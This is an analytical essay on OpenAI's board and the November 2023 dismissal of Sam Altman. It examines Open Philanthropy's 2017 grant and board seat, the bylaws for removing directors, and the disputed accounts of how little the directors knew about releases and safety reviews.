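# The November 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman as a test of effective altruist influence through AI company boards

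## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the strategy of influence through board seats

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as board chairman and resigned the same day. Three days later, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. At least two of the four had ties to effective altruism, a movement that had sought influence over AI companies partly through board seats.

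Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its supporters first became known for comparing global health charities. A large part of the movement then turned to the risks of advanced AI. Its members reasoned that systems more capable than people could do irreversible damage if their goals were wrong or their makers were careless, and that few people were working on the problem.

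For anyone who held that view, a handful of companies mattered a great deal. Their managers decided how fast to train larger models, how long to test a model before release and how many researchers to put on safety, and before 2023 hardly any law constrained those choices. Outside critics usually heard of a decision after the company had made it, but a director could ask about it beforehand, vote on it and, with enough allies, replace the person in charge. Influence through governance is the strategy of making an AI company safer by holding board seats, trusteeships or voting rights in it. The strategy had reached OpenAI by 2017, when a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy came with a board seat.

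In most startups, investors would be an obstacle to this strategy. Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, take seats on the board and often hold most of the votes, which gives them a large say in who runs the company. A director who blocked a profitable product for the sake of safety could expect to lose the seat. OpenAI looked more promising because its investors had no votes.

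### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit dating from December 2015, controlled the whole group. It had no shares and therefore no owners. Its certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes, chiefly funding AI research whose results would benefit the public. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it still controls the group under the name OpenAI Foundation, which it took in a restructuring in October 2025.

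The charity added a commercial arm in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping its mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple of their stake. The multiple for the first round of investors was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

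*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI's charity controlled its commercial arm through a small company that it wholly owned. The commercial arm was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns without governing. The charity's company was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The charity's company also managed another company below the partnership. The partnership held a majority stake in that company and Microsoft held a minority stake, which Aprill and colleagues put at 49 percent.

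Microsoft had committed $10 billion in cash and computing credits without getting a board seat or a vote in choosing directors. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors had little such recourse.

Tax law gave the charity another reason to keep control of the business. Aprill and colleagues cite an appeal court's ruling on a hospital charity that had moved its assets into a partnership with a for-profit firm. The court held that when the charity keeps control, judges presume that the partnership's work mainly serves the charitable purpose. If OpenAI's board had handed control to investors, it would have weakened the case for the charity's tax exemption as well as the board's ability to hold the business to the mission.

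OpenAI warned investors in a large purple box at the top of their paperwork that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement also advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It was less clear what the directors owed, and to whom. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, in which the "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and asks what a director's ordinary duty of loyalty to the corporation can mean beside it. Aprill and colleagues hold that the duty is to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. This answer is workable but leaves a great deal to the directors' judgment. Apart from the state attorneys general, who supervise charities, nobody outside the boardroom had a formal right to tell the directors that they had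 misread the mission.

### The rules for removing a director

The charity's bylaws date from January 2016 and are public because OpenAI had to attach them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general. They made the directors the charity's only "members", the people who elect and remove the board, so the few people on the board chose their own successors. In many nonprofits the members are a wider group.

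The double position mattered in practice because the two bodies followed different procedures. To act as a board, the directors needed either a meeting or the written consent of every director. Meetings required at least 48 hours' notice to every director if the notice was given by telephone or email. When the directors acted as members, a majority could act by signing a document, without holding a meeting or warning the rest. The members could remove any director this way, with or without cause. Removing an officer, such as the chief executive, was up to the board, which also needed no cause.

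Together, these clauses allowed four of six directors to dismiss the chief executive quickly. The four could remove the other two from the board in writing and then, as the entire board, dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. The directors may not have taken exactly this route in November 2023, and the text may have changed by then. The text set a maximum of seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had probably amended at least that clause.

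Later evidence suggests that the majority rule survived. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, found that before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter and a weak source on corporate law, but its account agrees with the bylaws.

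### Six directors and three departures

The board that met the crisis had six members, three of them employees of the company they oversaw.

| Director | Role at OpenAI | Employer | On the board by | Documented EA tie | Financial stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | OpenAI | August 2017 | None known | No equity, by his own account |
| Greg Brockman | President; chairman of the board | OpenAI | March 2019 | None known | Accounts conflict |
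| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | OpenAI | March 2019 | None known | Accounts conflict |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director | Quora, a question-and-answer website (chief executive) | March 2019 | None known | None |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | RAND Corporation, a research institute (adjunct) | March 2019 | Board member of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed EA projects | None |
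| Helen Toner | Outside director | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2021 | Earlier job at Open Philanthropy | None |

The March 2019 dates come from OpenAI's announcement of the capped-profit company. The list of board members on OpenAI's page now includes the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis, but TechCrunch's report on the announcement named Sue Yoon instead. The two lists agree on everyone in the table.

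Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, which matters because the structure relied on directors who would not gain from a decision in favour of profit. Under the 2019 rules, a minority of directors could hold a stake, but they could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Fortune (2023) reported a stricter rule, under which no director could hold any financial interest. Aprill and colleagues write only that the majority of those who dismissed Altman were independent and had no interest in the business. Their wording fits the 2019 rule better, because Sutskever was an employee and OpenAI had created the capped-profit company partly to give employees equity. By either account, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no financial stake in the company.

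McCauley and Toner were the two directors with documented ties to an effective altruist organisation or funder. Those ties do not show why they voted as they did, and how far effective altruism explains the vote is still disputed. With two of the six votes, they could call a special meeting of the board, but they needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to pass anything.

Even that coalition would have fallen short at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. The nine were these six, Zilis, the investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd. Zilis, Hoffman and Hurd all left during the year, Hoffman to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments and Hurd to run for president, and the board did not fill their places. With six directors, a majority was four, so the four directors other than Altman and Brockman could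 remove Altman only if they all agreed. If any one of them had voted with management, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed.

The four directors who dismissed Altman had the power to do so as much because Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had resigned as because of any design. Nothing suggests that the three left to make the dismissal possible. Two new directors friendly to Altman would have removed that power, because four votes would have been one short of a majority on a board of eight.

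### Formal and real authority

A majority of board seats confers formal authority, the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the outside examiners on a thesis jury have every right to reject a thesis. But if they first engage with it when it is finished, they usually have to accept it, because the student and the supervisor settled the matter months earlier.

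In their model, a superior has probability *E* of learning enough to judge a decision, and a subordinate has probability *e*. An informed superior chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, she does best to approve his proposal, because their interests overlap and her own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If a board is informed about one decision in five and its managers about nine in ten, management's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of cases, even though the board keeps the right to overrule it. The board's choice prevails in 20 percent, and in the other 8 percent nobody knows enough to act.

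Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift control towards subordinates, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and authority split among several people. Most of these apply to outside directors who have jobs elsewhere and oversee a company racing to release products. The model also suggests that giving safety-minded directors more power could leave them less informed, because executives whose aims differ sharply from theirs may tell them less for fear of how the directors would use the information.

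Information explains only part of OpenAI's case. A restaurant owner may know everything about her head chef and have a clear right to dismiss him, but she can't serve dinner if the whole kitchen leaves with him. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out quitting, though they note that it enters naturally once the superior's choice can badly hurt the subordinate. They also quote Herbert Simon's older definition, in which a boss has authority only as far as the worker permits it. Real authority in this wider sense is the ability to make a decision hold, and it depends on other people's cooperation as well as on knowledge. Aprill and colleagues, writing within weeks of the crisis and largely from press reports, thought that Altman had amassed so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

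Whether they were right is something evidence can settle, if the question is specific enough. It has four parts:

1. Could directors who put safety first obtain the information they needed? The bylaws gave every director a right to inspect the books and records. What counts is whether they learned of product launches and safety reviews in time to act, and whether they depended on Altman for what they knew.
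2. Could they take a decision against management's wishes?
3. Could they make it last, against staff who might leave and investors who had no vote but did have money and computing power?
4. Could they change what the company did, such as which models it released and after how much testing? A new chief executive who kept the old release schedule would have been a lasting decision with no effect on safety, while even a failed dismissal might have left stricter oversight behind it.

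## The 2017 grant that brought a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists the same grant on its website.

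OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits of the $30 million grant to come from working closely with OpenAI and taking part in its decisions on safety and governance, and only secondarily from the work the money would fund.

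### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy wanted to become involved with the few organisations in industry that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It looked for ones that were also advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, seemed to fit best. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

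The OpenAI grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in the field. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to one of the older nonprofits working on AI risk, an eighth of what OpenAI received.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement between them, though it expected new ones.

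Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings, and he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He meant to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He planned to gain real authority through information and persuasion. With weekly visits, he would see far more than most outside directors do, but the published plan included no veto over product releases and no special say over who ran the company.

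### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married that August, according to *Holden Karnofsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

The advisers' position is more awkward. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in singling out OpenAI and DeepMind. It did not say which ones, but at least two of its technical advisers worked for one of the two candidates. In its defence, few people in 2017 had the inside knowledge to judge an AI laboratory, and most of them worked in one. Open Philanthropy considered the existing relationships an advantage because they would help it and OpenAI communicate. It also disclosed the ties so that readers could discount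 its judgment.

After Karnofsky joined the board, Daniela Amodei took a job at OpenAI, so a director responsible for overseeing the company's governance was married to one of its managers. Karnofsky has since disclosed, in replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, that she holds equity in OpenAI. It is unclear whether the 2019 limits on directors with a financial stake covered a spouse's equity.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. He returned in September 2026 as a director of both the company and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

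### Less and less of the money

Open Philanthropy's grant gave it some financial leverage, since OpenAI would have noticed the loss of $10 million a year in 2017. Elon Musk, then co-chairman of the board, donated $38 million in OpenAI's early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The grant was about four-fifths of that amount, but still a minor part of what OpenAI hoped to raise. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) noted that people put it at 3 percent of the charity's eventual endowment. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with its own share and that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue.

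Microsoft's investments then changed the scale.

| Funder | Sum | When | Open Philanthropy's $30 million as a share of that sum | Seat on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $38 million | Early years | 79% | Until February 2018 |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 2019 | 3% | None |
| Microsoft | About $10 billion | 2023 | 0.3% | None |

These percentages overstate Open Philanthropy's leverage, because money already spent gives none. When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, Open Philanthropy had at most one yearly payment left to withhold, and that $10 million was 1 percent of Microsoft's commitment. After the three years ended, it had nothing to withhold unless it renewed the grant. By then even a single venture capital firm could outspend it. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million, according to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*. Sacra, which sells investment research, considered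 Microsoft the most influential stakeholder in OpenAI.

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal, gives the fullest list of past directors. It shows that Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. The board later grew, but departures in 2023 brought it back to six. Helen Toner, who joined as Karnofsky was leaving, therefore had one vote in six in November 2023, the same share he had in 2017, although Microsoft's latest investment was more than 300 times the size of the original grant.

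The structure had kept investors from buying votes, as intended, but it also left the safety-minded directors with nothing to bargain with except their own votes.

### How McCauley and Toner came to the board

Tasha McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she believed could resist pressure from investors. It is not known who proposed her. Loeber could not find out how she was appointed, and he assumed OpenAI had meant her to be independent of its funders.

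He was still uneasy about McCauley. She and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that, by his account, got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. He thought two directors with such a strong tie would vote alike too predictably. The tie is evidence of a shared network, which can shape a board as surely as a formal right to appoint directors, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy put McCauley on OpenAI's board.

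As chief executive, Altman also helped choose the directors who supervised him. Shivon Zilis, who was close to Musk and had kept him informed about OpenAI after he left the board, testified that Altman had invited her to become a director, according to Local News Matters (2026). Anyone he invited still needed the directors' votes to join.

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife was helping to build Anthropic, a rival AI company that she and her brother had founded with other former OpenAI staff. OpenAI (2021) had announced Toner's appointment on 8 September and introduced her as an expert on AI policy and strategy. Her name replaced Karnofsky's in the list of directors on OpenAI's website some time between October and November.

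Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take his place. EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner* states that he invited her, but it is an online profile of uncertain authority. The story is plausible, and if it is true, a departing director recommended Toner to his colleagues.

### A right or a custom?

A separate question is whether Open Philanthropy could have insisted on a successor. Loeber wrote that the seat "appeared to be permanent" and called it "bought-and-paid-for", but he cited no contract. A reader replied beneath his essay, also without citing a contract, that the deal had run for only three years and had long since expired.

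Open Philanthropy's published terms said that Karnofsky himself would join the board and mentioned no right to nominate a successor. The only period they gave was the three years of the grant. In January 2023 Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of the grant had been about getting a seat "for a few years", at an early and crucial stage of OpenAI's development. OpenAI's bylaws also gave no outside funder a vote in electing directors.

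On the public evidence, the grant secured a board seat only for Karnofsky, and only for a limited time. The three years ended in 2020, and he stayed for more than a year afterwards because his fellow directors let him. Toner's seat depended on the other directors from the start. Nothing Open Philanthropy published shows that it had a lasting right to a seat, though a private agreement could have granted one.

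### What the seat achieved up to 2021

Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and in more depth after three years, partly to ask whether it had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Little public evidence addresses that question. Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes on a board. Karnofsky said on the podcast that taking part in early decisions had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that had gone differently because of him.

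Karnofsky may not be free to give an example. In his forum replies, he said that he is still bound by confidentiality about what he learned as a director, and that he isn't free to share what he knows through his wife. So the absence of examples is weak evidence that there were none. But it also means that outsiders have to rely largely on the word of the people who paid for the seat to judge its value.

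Two events from Karnofsky's time on the board provide a little more evidence. He was a director in March 2019, when OpenAI created the capped-profit company, the largest governance decision of his term. Governance was half of his brief. A safety-minded director might well have asked for features of the new structure such as the cap on returns and the charity's control over the business, but no public account shows which of them, if any, came from him. The same decision opened OpenAI to investors who soon put in so much that his funder's money was trivial by comparison.

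The second event was the departure of Anthropic's founders. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, failed, and left to form Anthropic. The report dates this to 2021 and relies on three unnamed sources. If it is right, Karnofsky was probably still a director when his brother-in-law's group asked the board to remove the chief executive. The family tie may have given him better information than any other outsider on the board, but it also gave him a reason to stand aside. Whatever he did, one well-informed director was not enough to remove Altman, and the researchers who had cared most about safety concluded that they would do better elsewhere.

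### Money, endorsement and control

Critics within and around effective altruism have made two complaints about the grant. The simpler one is that it sped up a dangerous race. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, all else being equal, but he denied that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought OpenAI was more concerned with the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also said that the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions. In his forum replies, he added that the money was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and never crucial to it.

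Moskovitz saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit company before 2019, unless its first donors had given more. He hoped, but did not claim to know, that the grant had slowed things down. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the donor, and nobody can check what OpenAI's founders would have done.

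Benjamin Hoffman's complaint is harder to answer. He argued in 2017 that if $30 million was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously approval. A leading funder of AI safety work was vouching for a company building the technology. Hoffman therefore thought the grant's small size meant that Open Philanthropy had given up a great deal besides money. Open Philanthropy had hoped that OpenAI, as a leading laboratory, would lend legitimacy to research on AI risk. Both could happen at once, and some effective altruists believed that the implied endorsement of OpenAI mattered more than the cash because it encouraged talented people in the movement to take jobs there.

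Karnofsky's reply about the money doesn't answer this objection. The less OpenAI needed the $30 million, the less leverage the funder had, and the more likely it is that OpenAI valued the endorsement instead. Moskovitz recalled Altman's attitude as closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not" than to selling a seat to close a deal, and he pointed out that young companies commonly give their major backers a seat. This makes the offer sound friendly, and it was probably sincere, but it also suggests that Altman did not expect the new director to reduce his control much.

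## What the board could see of the company before November 2023

Influence through board seats depends first on what directors get to see, because a director can't vote on a release, or even ask about it, if she doesn't know about it. Holden Karnofsky had planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Helen Toner, who joined the board as he was leaving, learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

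Toner first described her complaints about Altman at length in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched recorded testimony from Toner, her fellow director Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. All three testified under oath, which gave them a strong reason not to lie, but anything they had only heard about from other people was still secondhand.

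Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection, and the directors who took over after the crisis rejected the account she and McCauley gave. OpenAI also argued that Musk was suing mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This is a good reason to be wary of how Musk's lawyers framed the evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt Toner, who had made the same complaints on the podcast two years earlier.

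### Why the outside directors depended on Altman

The outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, had jobs elsewhere and no staff of their own to sit in on product meetings or read internal messages, so most of what they knew about OpenAI was what its managers chose to tell them. Their right to inspect the company's books helped only if they knew what to look for, since a director is unlikely to ask for the safety review of a test she doesn't know is happening.

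Managers did show the board GPT-4 before its release. Toner told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that the directors saw a demonstration in the summer of 2022, about nine months before the model came out (Greenberg (2025), in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*). She found it "pretty mind-blowing". So the directors knew roughly how capable OpenAI's next model was. But they would not have learned from a demonstration who else was already using the model, or whether anyone had approved that use.

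The directors who worked at OpenAI knew far more, but Altman and Greg Brockman were the managers the board had to oversee, and Ilya Sutskever answered to Altman.

The staff were another possible source of information. Toner told Greenberg that quite a lot of people had bad things to say about "this powerful person" but feared what would happen to them if they spoke up. Each of them was better off keeping quiet as long as they expected Altman to stay in power, but the directors could hardly remove him without evidence from the staff.

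Adding an AI safety expert to the board might have helped. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) states that the board spent a year deadlocked over which expert to add, and that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked safety candidates, including one from Open Philanthropy. The digest is a poor source that garbles the candidate's name, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, management influenced both what the directors heard and whether anyone who could judge it joined the board.

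McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors therefore relied on Altman for the information they needed to oversee him.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying on the podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

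Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) described this as a vivid example of the secrecy and resistance to oversight that she alleged. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Toner was not surprised because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Toner said this had led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

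Toner knows first-hand how she found out about the release, but she is inferring Altman's motives. She has also given a milder explanation, telling SRF News, the Swiss broadcaster, that the episode showed how quickly AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. Altman may have not called the directors because he was in a hurry or because he dislikes supervision, and the release alone doesn't show which.

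"We" must mean the outside directors, since Altman and Brockman were on the board and obviously knew about the release, and a chief scientist is unlikely to have missed it. Shivon Zilis, an outside director at the time, supported the complaint when she testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she didn't take part in the vote to dismiss Altman, so she had no decision of her own to justify.

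Altman's defenders can reply that start-up boards often hear little about individual products, and that nobody thought ChatGPT was a major one. The second point is somewhat persuasive. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and it ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that developers could already use through OpenAI's paid service. By most accounts, the staff did not expect it to become so popular. A manager who thought he was adding a chat interface to an existing model may honestly have believed there was nothing to report.

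Even so, management decided which releases were minor. A board that hears only about the releases managers consider important can't catch the ones they misjudge, and ChatGPT was one of those. Toner told SRF News that in the following months companies including Google skipped internal safety procedures to bring out similar products. The underlying model was old, but ChatGPT's release changed how the whole industry competed, which was among the main things the directors were there to worry about.

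The comparison with start-ups is weaker. Directors of an ordinary start-up often represent its investors, who mostly want to know how fast it is growing and when it will run out of money. They can learn both well enough from regular accounts. OpenAI's directors had to judge whether the company was serving a charitable mission, so they needed to know which products it was about to release and how well it had tested them. Nobody else with the power to overrule management would ask about this if the directors didn't.

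Advance notice would have given the directors a chance to ask about the release, but it is harder to say what else it would have changed. They might well have approved the release, since they too could have taken it for a minor one.

### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, invests in young AI companies. Board members were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner also complained on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

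Nobody disputes the basic facts of this incident, unlike those of the others. When Altman's ownership of the fund became news in February 2024, OpenAI confirmed it and said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it. The company described the arrangement as temporary and denied that he had a financial interest in the fund. He gave up control of the fund that spring.

The explanation is plausible, and it addresses the suspicion that Altman was secretly enriching himself, but not the complaint that he failed to tell the board. The directors could enforce the 2019 voting limits on colleagues with a financial stake only if they knew what those colleagues owned. If Altman's ownership really was a formality, he could have explained it in a sentence at a board meeting and let the directors decide whether it mattered.

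Toner can say firsthand what Altman told her. She can't rule out that he told another director, though the surprise Hagey reports makes this less likely.

### The safety review that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Two further complaints concern the deployment safety board, an internal body in which OpenAI and Microsoft together reviewed new models before release. It was not part of the board of directors.

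Microsoft (2023) described its joint review process with OpenAI in a policy statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go through a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as a search engine. The review included trying to find out what the model could do. The companies had set up the process in 2021, expecting to need a comprehensive check on models before release.

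Toner did not think highly of the science behind the safety board's approvals. She testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and Lopatto took her to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. The safety board's methods, Toner said, became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Approval was therefore a modest guarantee, but it was useful to directors without technical staff because they could check whether the safety board had approved something without understanding the model.

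In the winter of 2022 Toner checked a claim Altman had made to the directors. He had told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. TBPN Digest adds that Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one of the three had approval.

Altman may have been careless rather than dishonest, as a chief executive can easily misremember which of several technical changes have cleared a review. Either way, once one such statement had turned out to be false, a careful director would have had to ask for documents every time, and people with full-time jobs elsewhere can't do that for long. Still, the episode is the best evidence that the directors had some power to obtain information, because Toner knew what to ask for and got an answer that contradicted Altman.

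### GPT-4 in India

Around the same time, Microsoft launched a test of GPT-4 in India, before the model's public release and without the safety board's formal approval. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman did not mention the test in a six-hour meeting of the directors, and an independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation.

The evidence about the test is thinner than the evidence about ChatGPT. The digest and the summary of Hagey's excerpt are so similar that both probably draw on her reporting, so they count as one source. The directors at the meeting knew first-hand what Altman and Brockman left out, but they knew about the test itself only from others. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. This confirms that the deployment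 mattered to the directors, but it doesn't establish how much Altman knew.

Microsoft ran the test, so it was the one that broke the rule, and Altman concealed the breach only if he knew about it by the time of the meeting. If he did, his silence is hard to excuse, because the first known failure of the company's main safety check was surely worth a few minutes of a six-hour meeting. If he didn't, the directors had a different problem, which was that OpenAI's chief executive could not see what Microsoft was doing with OpenAI's most advanced model.

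In either case, the nonprofit board had no way to find out by itself. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so no director could answer for Microsoft. The directors learned what they did because one of them happened to meet someone who knew.

### What Murati said about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Murati testified about a conversation with Altman over whether a new model had to go through the deployment safety board. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, the New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

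Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided that the model did not need the safety board's review. *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) recounts that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and that what he told her did not match what Altman had said. When a lawyer later asked her under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

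Murati has first-hand knowledge of both conversations, but she knew what the lawyers had decided only through Kwon, whose own sworn account would be better evidence on that point. She also could not know whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood something a lawyer told him. Her testimony supports only the conclusion that Harrison Dupré (2026) drew in *Under Threat of Perjury*, that Altman's statement was false to Murati's understanding.

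Murati has since founded a rival AI company, but she is a more persuasive witness than most. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and in November 2023 she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He asked David Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe (Piedmont Exedra). This is a reasonable opinion about a charity whose mission includes safety. But Schizer was not testifying to the facts, and a false statement about the lawyers does not prove that the model was released without a review.

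Unlike in the other incidents, Altman misinformed a senior executive rather than the directors, which in one respect is more troubling. Murati managed OpenAI's engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. She could ask the general counsel what he had really said, and she discovered that Altman's statement was untrue only because she did. An outside director who heard the same statement at a board meeting would have had much less reason to doubt it. The directors learned of such problems mainly because executives, including Murati, chose to bring their concerns to the board, some in memos.

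### How much proof the directors needed

None of these incidents alone would prove that Altman deceived the board. Toner said the directors took so long to act because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding" explanation of why something was no big deal. After years of this, she said, all four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Both can speak first hand about the board's loss of trust, but McCauley's further claim, that a "toxic culture" had developed in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, rested on what the board was hearing from people inside the company.

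Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose each of four incidents is twice as likely under a chief executive who hides things from his board as under one who is merely disorganised. Together they would multiply the odds of concealment by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. A director who at first thought Altman was four times as likely to be merely disorganised as to be hiding things would end up with those odds reversed.

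The calculation works only if the incidents were independent, and they weren't entirely. A director who already distrusts a chief executive will notice more of his omissions and find his excuses less convincing, so later incidents deserve less weight than earlier ones. People who hear only the complaints also don't learn how often Altman kept the board informed, as he did with the GPT-4 demonstration.

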